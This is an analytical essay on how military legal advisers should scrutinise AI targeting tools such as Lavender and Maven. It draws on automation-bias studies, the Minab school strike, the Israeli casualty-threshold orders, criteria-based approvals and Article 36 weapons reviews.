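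The cadets switched almost twice as often when told that the source had been extensively tested, in 8.5 per cent of rounds against 4.6 per cent. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. The cadets were responding to an assurance they could not check, and a legal adviser who is told that engineers have thoroughly tested a system is in much the same position.

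The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a military decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that more detailed information removed the difference. He found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

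If these results hold outside the laboratory, concealing a machine's role is more harmful than it first appears, because participants were more cautious about a recommendation when they knew it came from a machine. An Israeli commander whose report did not mention the software had no such reason for caution. A detailed explanation that makes people more willing to approve a strike is also helpful only if the recommendation is good.

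Experiments by the Australian Army Research Centre found that AI inputs made no detectable difference to decisions, for better or worse. The participants seemed confident enough in what they could perceive directly. A lawyer at a headquarters perceives almost nothing directly and has to rely on the file, so the finding may not apply to that lawyer.

One Israeli officer who checked Lavender's output said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and cite the Post's investigation, in which vetting took between three minutes and five hours. But the same investigation describes soldiers who attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Both accounts could be accurate for different units or weeks.

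Volunteers in an experiment also have no commander demanding more targets. Kahn and colleagues note that an army could use its procedures to make people trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, which would be an organisational decision rather than an individual bias. Halving the corroboration rule was a decision of that kind. Kahn and colleagues' experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Some staff at Central Command may have made this error before Minab, when they expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

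### Human sources are opaque too

Defenders of these systems can reply that nobody can inspect an informant's reasoning either. An essay in War on the Rocks questions the assumption, behind demands to see into the "AI black box", that human decision-makers are more transparent. An informant may be settling a family feud, and an experienced analyst may be unable to say why a photograph looks wrong. People also invent reasons for decisions after making them, just as language models can. Lawyers have approved strikes based on this sort of evidence for decades, usually without examining the analysts' conclusions in depth.

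The reply is right that complete transparency is too high a standard. Machines are easier to examine in one respect, because engineers can run a model on ten thousand old cases, or change one fact and run it again, which nobody can do with an informant. Forces therefore have reason to run these tests and no excuse for withholding the results from their lawyers.

Unlike a score, a human source can answer questions, and one person's mistakes tend to affect fewer people than a model's. An informant with a grudge may put three innocent men on a list, while a model that treats moving house as suspicious can wrongly add thousands. Comparing the men's files would not expose the model's mistake, because the pattern they share would look like corroboration.

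Replacing people with software can also leave lawyers with fewer people to question. Three people told the Post that the Israeli intelligence unit had cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders whom it considered resistant to AI. By October 2023, 60 per cent of its employees worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. A lawyer would have had fewer experts to ask whether "watermelons" in a conversation meant something else.

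### Questions that need no technical training

An adviser can learn a good deal about the man with the score of 91 by asking the analyst ordinary questions.

- **Did software suggest him, and did it write any part of this file?** If so, the adviser can ask to see the recording or document behind each important claim.
- **What do we know about him that the software did not use?** If the answer is "nothing", the file has no independent corroboration.
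- **What exactly is the system looking for?** Links to Hamas are not the same as membership of its military wing.
- **How could an innocent person get this score?** For a displaced man, the answer may be that he moved house and borrowed his brother's phone.
- **Of the last hundred people it flagged here, how many were wrong, and how did anyone find out?** "Here" is important, because a figure from before the evacuation may no longer apply. If the analyst counts everyone killed in a strike as a correct identification, the figure is worthless.
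- **Who set the cut-off, and has it changed?** A recent reduction to produce more targets is a reason for more checking.
- **What did you find that counts against him?** An analyst who has not looked for such evidence has only done half of the work.

Sometimes nobody will know why the system nominated a target. That unanswered question should go in the file, whether the adviser declines to give an opinion or approves the strike on conditions. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls for the decisions of operators, commanders and legal advisers to be recorded in a form that an independent reviewer can trace. If the person targeted turns out to have been a civilian, such a record would let the reviewer see whether the adviser asked where the score came from and what the analyst answered.

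## How far lawyers defer to intelligence assessments

Intelligence staff normally establish the facts about a target, and the lawyer applies the law to them. If analysts say that a villa is a command post, the lawyer accepts this and advises whether the force may bomb it in that location, at that time and with the chosen weapon. An adviser who asks how an innocent man could have scored 91 on a machine-generated list is doing more than this division of labour requires.

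### "Lawful if this is a command post"

A legal opinion that relies on an intelligence assessment is conditional. An adviser who approves a strike on a villa assessed to be a command post means that the strike is lawful if that assessment is correct. This condition is easy to leave out because, unlike an instruction to strike only at night, it doesn't require anyone to do anything.

Suppose an analyst reports with moderate confidence, based on radio signals and one informant, that a battalion staff has used a villa since May. The target folder is titled "Battalion command post". The legal adviser writes that a strike would be lawful if the assessment is correct, but the target list has room only for "Legal: yes". At the evening briefing, an officer tells the commander that the lawyers have cleared the command post. The commander hears more certainty than the analyst or the adviser expressed,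 and may take the adviser's "yes" as a second confirmation of the facts, although the adviser got them from the analyst.

If analysts are right about eight in ten of the buildings they identify as military targets, a lawyer who relies on their assessments and applies the law perfectly to 50 of those buildings will approve all 50, and about ten of the strikes will hit misidentified buildings.

Misidentifying a building also distorts the legal judgments that follow. Orenstein (2026), a retired US Army judge advocate, points out in *When Intelligence Fails* that an officer who mistakes a school for an unoccupied military facility may expect very few civilian deaths, so the strike will look proportionate.

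The analysts' facts may also contain legal conclusions, in labels such as "command post" and "operative." A house where an officer sleeps is not necessarily a command post, and a lawyer who accepts that label without asking what happens in the house lets the analyst answer part of the legal question.

### The reasonable commander and the rule on doubt

A commander's decision can be mistaken and still lawful if a reasonable commander would have made it with the information reasonably available at the time. An American tribunal at Nuremberg applied this approach in 1948 to Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops had laid waste to northern Norway because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges acquitted him on that charge because of how the danger had appeared to him. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person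 would have expected when "making reasonable use of the information available". Honest ignorance is therefore a weak defence for a commander whose staff already had the correct information on file.

Commanders have to seek better information, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges them to do everything feasible to verify a target. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal said that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system". The ICRC's 1987 commentary says that planners have to rely on what others tell them, but that even slight doubt obliges them to ask for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance.

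For years the United States and the ICRC disagreed about whether to presume protection when doubt remains. The July 2023 revision of the American manual narrowed the gap by accepting that presumption unless the available information indicates a military objective. The remaining difference is mostly about how much doubt triggers the presumption. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting requires as much certainty as anyone can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. The American manual sets no comparable standard and stresses good-faith decisions based on the information available. Britain declared when it ratified the Protocol that the presumption for people applies only when "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment.

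None of these versions helps much when a record is wrong but shows no sign of uncertainty. An entry of "naval base" raises no doubt, and under the American wording it counts as information indicating a military objective. Protection then depends on the duty to verify.

### Verifying a machine's output

Israel says that its analysts verify targets in the same way whether or not software suggested them. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that checks at the end of the process may not be enough. He divides the process into stages, in which a force decides who or what is a lawful target, chooses a method for recognising them, selects the features to look for, applies these, and locates the target. He illustrates this with press accounts of Lavender, without vouching for them. An error at any stage can kill civilians, so in his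 view the duty to verify covers every stage. He gives the example of a force that carefully establishes that a factory is a lawful target, then bombs from so high that the pilots cannot tell it from civilian factories nearby.

Some features, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, settle the legal question directly. Others, such as a uniform or frequent changes of phone, are proxies, and are only as useful as their correlation with the legally relevant facts. Wolf's first precaution is therefore to measure how many of the system's proposals are wrong. The error rate also helps determine which other precautions are feasible, which Wolf judges by weighing the civilians spared against the military disadvantage. A slower method that halves the errors removes 100 mistakes from every 1,000 proposals if two in ten are wrong, but only five if one in 100 is wrong. The law might require a day's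 delay in the first case but not in the second.

Wolf describes two ways for an operator to catch the remaining errors: checking whether the result seems right given the machine's data, or applying evidence that the system did not have. The second is likely to work better, because a wrong entry in the data will usually look as plausible to the operator as it did to everyone who saw it earlier. Suppose 200 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and analysts catch half of the errors. They pass on 900 proposals, 100 of which are still wrong, so a lawyer who defers to them will be giving opinions on a list in which one target in nine is a mistake.

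Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. A commander who never asked for the error rate, or who could not learn what a score was based on, will find it hard to show that this reliance was reasonable.

### The Minab school strike

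Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School, a girls' school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that dates the wall between them to between 2013 and 2016. According to Orenstein, the watchtowers also came down, three public entrances opened, and blue and pink decorations appeared on the walls. The school had had an online presence for years.

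The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the Pentagon's main target databases, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that entry to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current imagery. An analyst's 2019 note about changes at the site was in a separate system. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that staff reviewed the building again in later years but still did not update the main database. Targeting officials used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. But a commercial image from 2018 clearly shows the painted walls and the football pitch, so either the reported age is wrong or the officials had a much poorer image.

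The American and Israeli attack began at 9.45 a.m. local time on 28 February 2026. The provincial governor said the school was struck an hour later, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Between 170 and 264 pupils were there. In Orenstein's account, three missiles struck the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and the second hit that room. The Los Angeles Times counts two missiles.

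Counts of the dead also differ. In April the Minab prosecutor gave a toll of 156, including 120 pupils, and United Nations investigators cited it in their September report, according to *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The news outlet Drop Site interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, and also reports at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. The figure of 156 has the best support, although Drop Site and the UN may have relied on the same Iranian official.

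### What the investigations have established

ProPublica reports that President Trump said on 7 March, without evidence, that Iran had carried out the strike. The next day Bellingcat, a group that analyses open-source material, said it had authenticated video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. No other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. A preliminary American inquiry also pointed to a US missile, and the military opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

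Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the report was later delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. A House bill would require it to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completion, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline by calling the inquiry unfinished. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

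The public does not know whether a judge advocate reviewed the school's entry, what the file contained or what any legal opinion said. American doctrine puts judge advocates in the targeting process at every level of command, so a lawyer probably approved the entry at some point, perhaps as one line in a long list. Orenstein thinks legal review would have missed the error because it would have started from the agency's outdated classification, and he blames the system rather than an individual. His account fits a review that accepts the classification, but a lawyer who asked how old it was might have caught the error.

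Accounts of AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school vary widely. According to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, officials first told the New York Times that human error was probably the cause and that AI was unlikely to be. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear, but also cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The officials who later described the inquiry made the narrower claim that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven to catch old intelligence. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or independently decided to attack the school.

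On this evidence, software did not create the error. The school had separated from the base by about 2016, before the Pentagon started the project that became Maven. But software may have made it harder to notice. Orenstein warns that a tool like Maven can give an old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence". Woodcock and Dorsey criticise faster targeting for reducing the chances to check, and see Minab as an example. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* doubts that anyone can neatly separate human error from systems that shape how people process intelligence.

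In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians after a misidentification. The 2015 strike predates Maven, so the Pentagon could make this kind of mistake without it. But Central Command's overreliance on Maven to catch old data is a newer problem, because it could only arise once staff had the system.

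### Was the strike lawful?

Orenstein considers the strike unlawful on its face, because the school was a civilian object and the rule on distinguishing civilian objects from military ones is objective. The more forgiving American reading accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful, but he argues that failing to check the school's current status would separately violate the duty to verify. The building was fixed, it had been a school for about ten years, and unclassified satellite images showed the change. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

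Orenstein also asks whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles. If operators knew what the first missile had hit, or had programmed the rest to follow without a human check, that would raise a further problem under the duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

He doubts that a war crimes prosecution would succeed unless someone knew the building was a school. The UN investigators, whose standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's, nevertheless found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

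*The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) suggests questions for the Pentagon's investigators and also discusses the defender's obligations. Iran should have thought hard about children attending school beside a naval base. But under the Protocol, a defender's failure does not release the attacker from its own duties, and the nearby base did not make the school a lawful target.

In *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) considered whether there had been a violation. They wrote in November, when much more evidence was public than Orenstein had in March. The disclosure of the 2019 note strengthens Orenstein's argument about verification, because the United States already held information that should have prompted a check. It is weaker evidence about the commander's responsibility, since the commander may not have been able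 to see the note. Under the standard set out after the 1999 bombing, the harder question is why the American intelligence system kept an analyst's warning separate from the target database.

### How much a lawyer should question

Lawyers have good reasons to defer to analysts. Most lawyers cannot tell a missile carrier from a water tanker in a grainy image, and they may lack the clearance to learn who an informant is. A lawyer who overrules the analysts on such points will sometimes block a lawful strike on a real command post, and soldiers may die as a result. Analysts may also become less careful if they think the lawyers will repeat their work.

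These are good arguments against redoing the intelligence, but they do not justify accepting it without questions. Article 57 makes the quality of the checking a legal matter, and an adviser cannot say whether planners did everything feasible to verify a target without knowing what they did. An adviser can ask about this without being an intelligence analyst, just as a judge who knows no chemistry can ask when the police took a blood sample, who handled it and whether a second laboratory got the same result.

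Lawyers reviewing a target can ask about the age, source and independence of the evidence. The information in a record may be much older than the date on it. If Zee News is right about the later reviews at Minab, a recent review date might have made the target's entry seem more reliable than it was.

Lawyers can easily overlook whether the sources supporting a target are independent of one another. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after planners relied on an outdated map. In its official explanation to China, the United States admitted that later database checks had been circular, because they compared the target with information from the same mistaken analysis. Software can make such circularity harder to notice. One old record may appear as a database entry, a symbol on Maven's map and a sentence in the target folder, and a busy lawyer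 could mistake these for three sources.

Lawyers often lack the time to ask all of this about every target, so the file should already contain the date of the latest image, the origin of the classification and any independent confirmation. Some targeting experts also want an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That would be an easy way to check buildings, but useless for a moving truck.

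The adviser can also word the approval so that its condition is less likely to get lost when someone copies it onto the target list. For a villa, the approval might read "lawful only if imagery from the last 48 hours confirms military use; expires Friday". Someone then has to get the imagery by Friday, or the approval lapses.

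## Approving criteria instead of individual targets

In criteria approval, a lawyer approves a test or a whole class of targets instead of an individual target. For example, a lawyer might approve a strike on one villa, with the approval lapsing on Friday unless fresh imagery confirms military use. If the lawyer leaves out the address, the same wording could cover every villa on a list. Criteria approval saves a great deal of legal work because the lawyer reads one test and other people, or software, apply it to each target.

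### From uniforms to scores

The most familiar test is membership of the enemy's armed forces. Under the American military's standing rules of engagement, once the proper authority declares a force hostile, troops may attack its members without waiting for a hostile act. Lawyers advise on the declaration but leave troops to identify individual members. If the enemy wears uniforms, troops can recognize members by sight and mainly have to watch for anyone who is surrendering or wounded. A declaration against a group without uniforms is much harder to apply because troops have to work out who belongs to it.

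In a signature strike, the attacker does not know the targets' names but attacks them because their behaviour matches a pattern, or "signature", that it associates with militants. The CIA began these strikes in Pakistan in about 2008, and in 2012 the White House allowed the agency and the military to carry out similar strikes in Yemen. The US government has never published a full list of signatures, and possible ones differ widely in how well they fit the law. Men who load mortars onto a truck and drive towards a battle are directly participating in hostilities, whoever they are, but men of fighting age who gather in a district where militants operate may be civilians attending a wedding.

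Even a good signature covers only part of what the law requires. In January 2015 an American drone strike on a compound near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. President Obama said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had led officials to believe it was an al-Qaeda compound with no civilians present. It was an al-Qaeda compound, but officials did not know the hostages were there.

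Casualty thresholds determine who may approve a strike, based on how many civilians staff expect it to kill. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Donald Rumsfeld, then the defence secretary, had to approve any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Commanders reportedly proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved them all. American forces later used such thresholds, known as non-combatant casualty cut-off values, in strikes against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon removed them from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily.

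A threshold is compatible with the law as long as the officer who approves a strike below it still asks whether the expected deaths would be excessive. In her policy note for HCSS, Jessica Dorsey doubts that this always happens. A fixed number can replace the individual assessment the law requires. It can also act as an anchor, so that officers judge an estimate of twelve deaths by its distance from the limit.

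The newest kind of test is whether a person's score is above a cut-off, as with Lavender. In a 2023 lecture, the head of an Israeli military data science centre described ranking people by their likeness to known militants, and added that humans still made the decisions.

### The Lavender authorisation and the October 2023 order

According to the +972 investigation *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), the Israeli army at first used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the Gaza war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers general permission to adopt the lists. From that point, sources said, officers had to treat the identification of a junior militant much like an order, without having to examine the raw intelligence. The only remaining steps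 before a strike were a 20-second check that the target was a man and then a look at collateral damage.

Sampling is a sensible way to test a list. If the sample was 400 people, chance would shift a result of 90 per cent by only about three points either way. But if the checkers counted Hamas clerks as correct, the sample could not show how many people on the list were lawful targets. Elsewhere Abraham describes the other 10 per cent as people outside the military wing, so it is unclear what the checkers were counting.

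Because the short check consisted of listening for a male voice, it would also have missed what one officer, B., called the most common mistake. In these cases, a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and the army bombed that man at home with his family.

The other main report, on casualty thresholds, is Kingsley's *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024), a New York Times investigation based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to strike targets that had never been a priority, including the lowest-ranking fighters, and to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian harm. The limit was sometimes five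 civilians and rarely ten or more.

The order also made the "knock on the roof" optional. In 2014 the Israeli military telephoned neighbours and gave this warning before striking the house of Shaldan al-Najjar, an Islamic Jihad commander, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023 it bombed the house where he was visiting his siblings, without warning. His brother said the strike killed al-Najjar and 20 of his relatives. The number of deaths the officers had expected is not known.

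A second order, on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, enough for 25 strikes at 20 civilians each. Military officials called it a precaution to limit the number of strikes, though Michael Schmitt told the Times that officers might read it as a quota. The leadership removed the limit two days after the order. In November it began to require special permission for strikes that would endanger more than ten civilians when the targets were low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. By late January, nearly all strikes on these militants that put civilians at risk needed special permission.

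The Israeli military disputes both reports. Its statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) denies that it uses AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture. In its reply to the Times, the IDF (2025) denied that commanders had sweeping authority to endanger 20 civilians in each strike. It said that thresholds only determine which level of command must approve a strike, often for non-legal reasons, and that every commander must still assess proportionality each time. Three officers had told the Times that units treated a listing in Lavender as sufficient. The IDF said that it was unaware of any unit doing so and that this would breach its protocols.

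The accounts of the threshold partly agree. An order that lets a mid-ranking officer approve strikes expected to kill up to 20 people "sets the approval level" in the IDF's terms and "gives authority to risk 20 civilians" in the Times's. The accounts differ over how officers handled strikes below the limit. Abraham's sources said nobody weighed the advantage of killing a particular junior militant against the expected harm. If so, officers were applying the number instead of the legal test, whatever the regulations required.

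B. said that the permitted number of civilian deaths for each junior militant was 15 in the first week, dropped to five, and then rose again. These changes are easier to explain as policy than as law, which supports the IDF's description of what thresholds are for. They also make the thresholds a poor guide to whether a strike was proportionate. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and retired judge advocate, and Charles Wald, a retired general, argue in an opinion piece summarised by CERL that the Times misunderstood what proportionality requires. A higher threshold is not in itself a violation, since the number of civilians killed does not alone determine whether a strike is lawful.

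### What lawyers are said to have approved

Abraham attributes the decision to adopt Lavender's lists to the army as a whole. He refers to lawyers most clearly when he reports on civilian deaths. A., who worked in a target operations room, said that the army's international law department had never before given such "sweeping approval" for so many civilian deaths. If he is right, lawyers approved a criterion that covered thousands of strikes. But A. was an intelligence officer, and he may have known only that the order reached him with legal backing.

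Kingsley notes that a military lawyer is often among the officers who examine an attack plan, but does not say who gave legal clearance to the October order. In its reply, the IDF assigns the proportionality assessment to commanders and does not mention lawyers. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, describe a larger role for lawyers, in which legal advisers receive the software's recommendations in a "target room". Mimran adds that the advisers and the commander sometimes send recommendations back.

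Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, cites that account but doubts that lawyers could have reviewed each target carefully in the first week. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott guesses that perhaps ten lawyers were working on targeting at any one time. Those lawyers would have had nearly 17 minutes for each target, which is tight but not obviously impossible. Any targets that lawyers reviewed but nobody struck would have reduced that time, while targets prepared in advance might have needed only a short second look. These figures therefore can't establish whether lawyers reviewed individual files or approved whole classes of targets.

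Cox, a former American judge advocate, replied to the essay and objected to its assumption that lawyers must see every file. He had taken part in thousands of reviews and thought them the best practice when there was time, but said that large-scale combat does not always leave time for them. On this view, approving criteria is a normal practice in war.

### Three tests against the law

*Precision and Balance in the Contemporary Law of Targeting* (2015) divides the law on an attack into five elements: the target, the weapon, the execution of the attack, the harm to civilians and the location. An attack must satisfy the rules on all five. A criterion can often settle the target element in advance, and it can specify a weapon. How much it leaves undecided depends on the kind of target, as three hypothetical criteria illustrate.

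A lawyer might approve strikes on "any rocket launcher in firing position". A launcher is a military objective by its nature, so the presumption of civilian status hardly arises, and the lawyer does not need to know who owns it or what it was doing last week. Someone still has to confirm that the object is a launcher and not, for example, an irrigation pipe. Someone also has to consider nearby civilians, because a launcher in a schoolyard is still a military objective. If the lawyer adds "at least 500 metres from any occupied building, with live video", these conditions resolve most of the legal questions, and launchers closer to buildings can go to individual review.

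The second test is "the home of any person scored above 90". A lawyer who approves it accepts the inferences that the score identifies a member of the armed group, that the address is his, and that he is there tonight. If any of these is wrong, there may be only civilians in the house. Even if all are right, one man scored above 90 may command a rocket unit and live alone, while another may be a lookout asleep beside nine relatives. A proportionality assessment, as Gillard (2018) describes it, compares the weight of the harm with the weight of the advantage, and the criterion establishes neither.

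Adding "and no more than 20 expected civilian deaths" does not fix the problem with the second test. Killing the lookout may not justify any of the nine deaths, while stopping the commander from launching rockets at a town might justify more than one. The estimate may also be badly wrong. Kingsley reports that Israeli officers often assumed a building's residents had left at the same rate as the neighbourhood's phones. Under that assumption, a house in a mostly empty part of Gaza City would have held only a handful of people on 16 November 2023. Surviving brothers from the family who lived there said that 52 people were sheltering in it and at least 42 died. An officer who correctly applied the limit of 20 could still have approved the strike on that house.

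The third test, "any building that three or more listed persons visit in a week", is the weakest. It treats a building as military because of its use, but visiting is not a military use. If one adult in 40 is on the list, a bakery with 400 adult customers a week will receive about ten listed visitors, while a hidden command post may receive five. The bakery therefore meets the test more easily than the command post, and a clinic or a mosque would also meet it easily. In cases of doubt, the presumption of civilian status protects the bakery, the clinic and the mosque. The visits could justify drone surveillance of a building, but not an attack on it.

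Approving a class of targets works best where the nature of the object settles most of the legal question and the criterion excludes civilians. It works badly for objects that are military objectives only because of their use, since that use can change. A house stops being a military objective when the fighters leave, but it still meets the criterion. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be disproportionate also falls on people who know about that attack, and a lawyer who approved the criterion a month earlier does not know about it.

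### One error, many targets

A lawyer's mistake about a single file affects one target, but an error in a criterion or a model affects every target selected with it. According to one of Abraham's sources, who worked with the team that trained Lavender, the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry in the training data. This could affect many people besides those employees, because the software would learn to flag people who communicate as they do.

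Suppose a lawyer approves strikes on "Hamas operatives", and the resulting list has 20,000 names. If 1,000 of them are civil defence workers and ordinary police officers, who are generally civilians under the law, one loosely defined term has exposed 1,000 civilians to attack. A lawyer who reviewed each name might have noticed, for example, that one of the men drove a fire engine.

Changing the threshold can have the same effect without anyone rewriting the criterion. B. told Abraham that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the score at which they attacked, and that a broader definition of an operative brought in police and civil defence personnel. Another officer said he had once, on his own initiative, added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets came home, because the number of attacks had fallen.

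Suppose a sample finds that a list of 10,000 people is 90 per cent accurate, so that 1,000 names are wrong. Officers then lower the cut-off and add another 10,000 people, of whom only 70 per cent belong on the list. The list now has 4,000 wrong names out of 20,000, an error rate of 20 per cent, but the approval is still based on the sample that found 10 per cent. If the lawyer approved "persons above the current cut-off", officers can accurately say that the wording covers the larger list, and the lawyer may never learn that the cut-off changed.

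### Rules of engagement and safeguards

Defenders of criteria approval can reply that rules of engagement have always defined targets by class. No lawyer reviews each enemy soldier before an infantryman fires, and an army that required this could not fight. Nasu (2025) distinguishes between outside reviewers, who apply the law by evaluating operations, and armed forces, which apply it by building it into training and supervision. Within armed forces, lawyers have much of their influence before anyone has seen a target. Cox said that his best outcome was for commanders and staff to recognise legal problems themselves and bring them to him.

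The infantry comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a lawyer must approve every shot. It is weaker as a defence of scores, because an infantryman sees the man in front of him and has to hold fire if that man raises his hands. An officer who has only heard a male voice on a recording has no comparable chance to notice that the rule does not fit. Wright treats codified rules of engagement as necessary, but as sufficient only when a force applies them subject to its wider legal obligations. The safety of a class rule therefore depends heavily on what the last person to apply it can see, and on whether that person can refuse to apply it. The IDF accepts this principle by insisting on an individual assessment for every strike, so its dispute with the intelligence officers is about what happens in practice.

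An expiry date is the simplest safeguard for an approval. The approval should also end if the facts behind it change. For example, if a lawyer approved a class of strikes because a district was empty, the approval should end when families start to return.

Regular sampling can catch a list that is getting worse. If staff check 100 new names a week and the error rate is 10 per cent, they should find about ten mistakes. If the rate rises to 20 per cent, they should find about 20, which is too many to explain by chance. Some of the sample should come from people just above the cut-off, where mistakes are likely to be most common. The checkers should test whether each person fits the legal category, such as membership of the military wing, rather than whether they have a loose affiliation. Forces also need to sample their collateral damage estimates. Eleven officers told Kingsley that the Israeli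 military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in reviews after strikes, which made it almost impossible to tell how accurate the estimates were.

A lawyer should review the criteria again after any change to the cut-off, the definition, the data, the weapon or the permitted number of deaths. The lawyer can make this enforceable by writing the cut-off and version into the approval, as in "score of 95 or above, version of 3 May", so that a list made at 90 has no approval. A two-hour review of such a change takes as long as six individual reviews of 20 minutes each, but the change may add thousands of people to the list.

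## Relying on earlier testing and legal review of the system

An approval limited to "version of 3 May" is only as reliable as the testing of that version, which the legal adviser will not have done. The adviser's only evidence of that testing may be a line in the target package, or a remark from an analyst, that the system "has been validated".

A tester who says that a model for finding military trucks in drone video has been validated may mean that it found most of the trucks in 1,000 labelled images. The legal adviser may take this to mean that the model works at night in the district under review, that its results can help show what a building is for, and that another lawyer has found its use lawful. None of these conclusions follows from the test. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing Maven correctly identified tanks 60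 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are probably out of date, but an adviser who knew only the 60 per cent figure would have greatly overestimated the system's accuracy in snow.

### What reviewers ask in a weapons review

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state must determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this duty lasts from when a state first studies an item until the item enters service. A state that buys a system must do its own review and cannot adopt the manufacturer's opinion. Reviewers consider the normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

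The Protocol does not specify who should conduct the reviews. It could be a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser, though Buchan doubts that people at the front could get the technical help they would need to review complex AI. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to conduct reviews.

Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, describe the American procedure in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. An Army national security law office reviews each weapon on behalf of the service's top lawyer before troops receive it. Reviewers first ask whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. They then consider restrictions on its use, the plan for employing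 it, and any training or rules of engagement it needs.

Software that recommends targets would pass the first stage easily. It injures nobody directly, and no treaty bans it. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, and that is hard to argue about a tool whose suggestions are usually right. A targeting lawyer therefore learns little from the fact that it passed, and much more from the conditions the reviewers attached.

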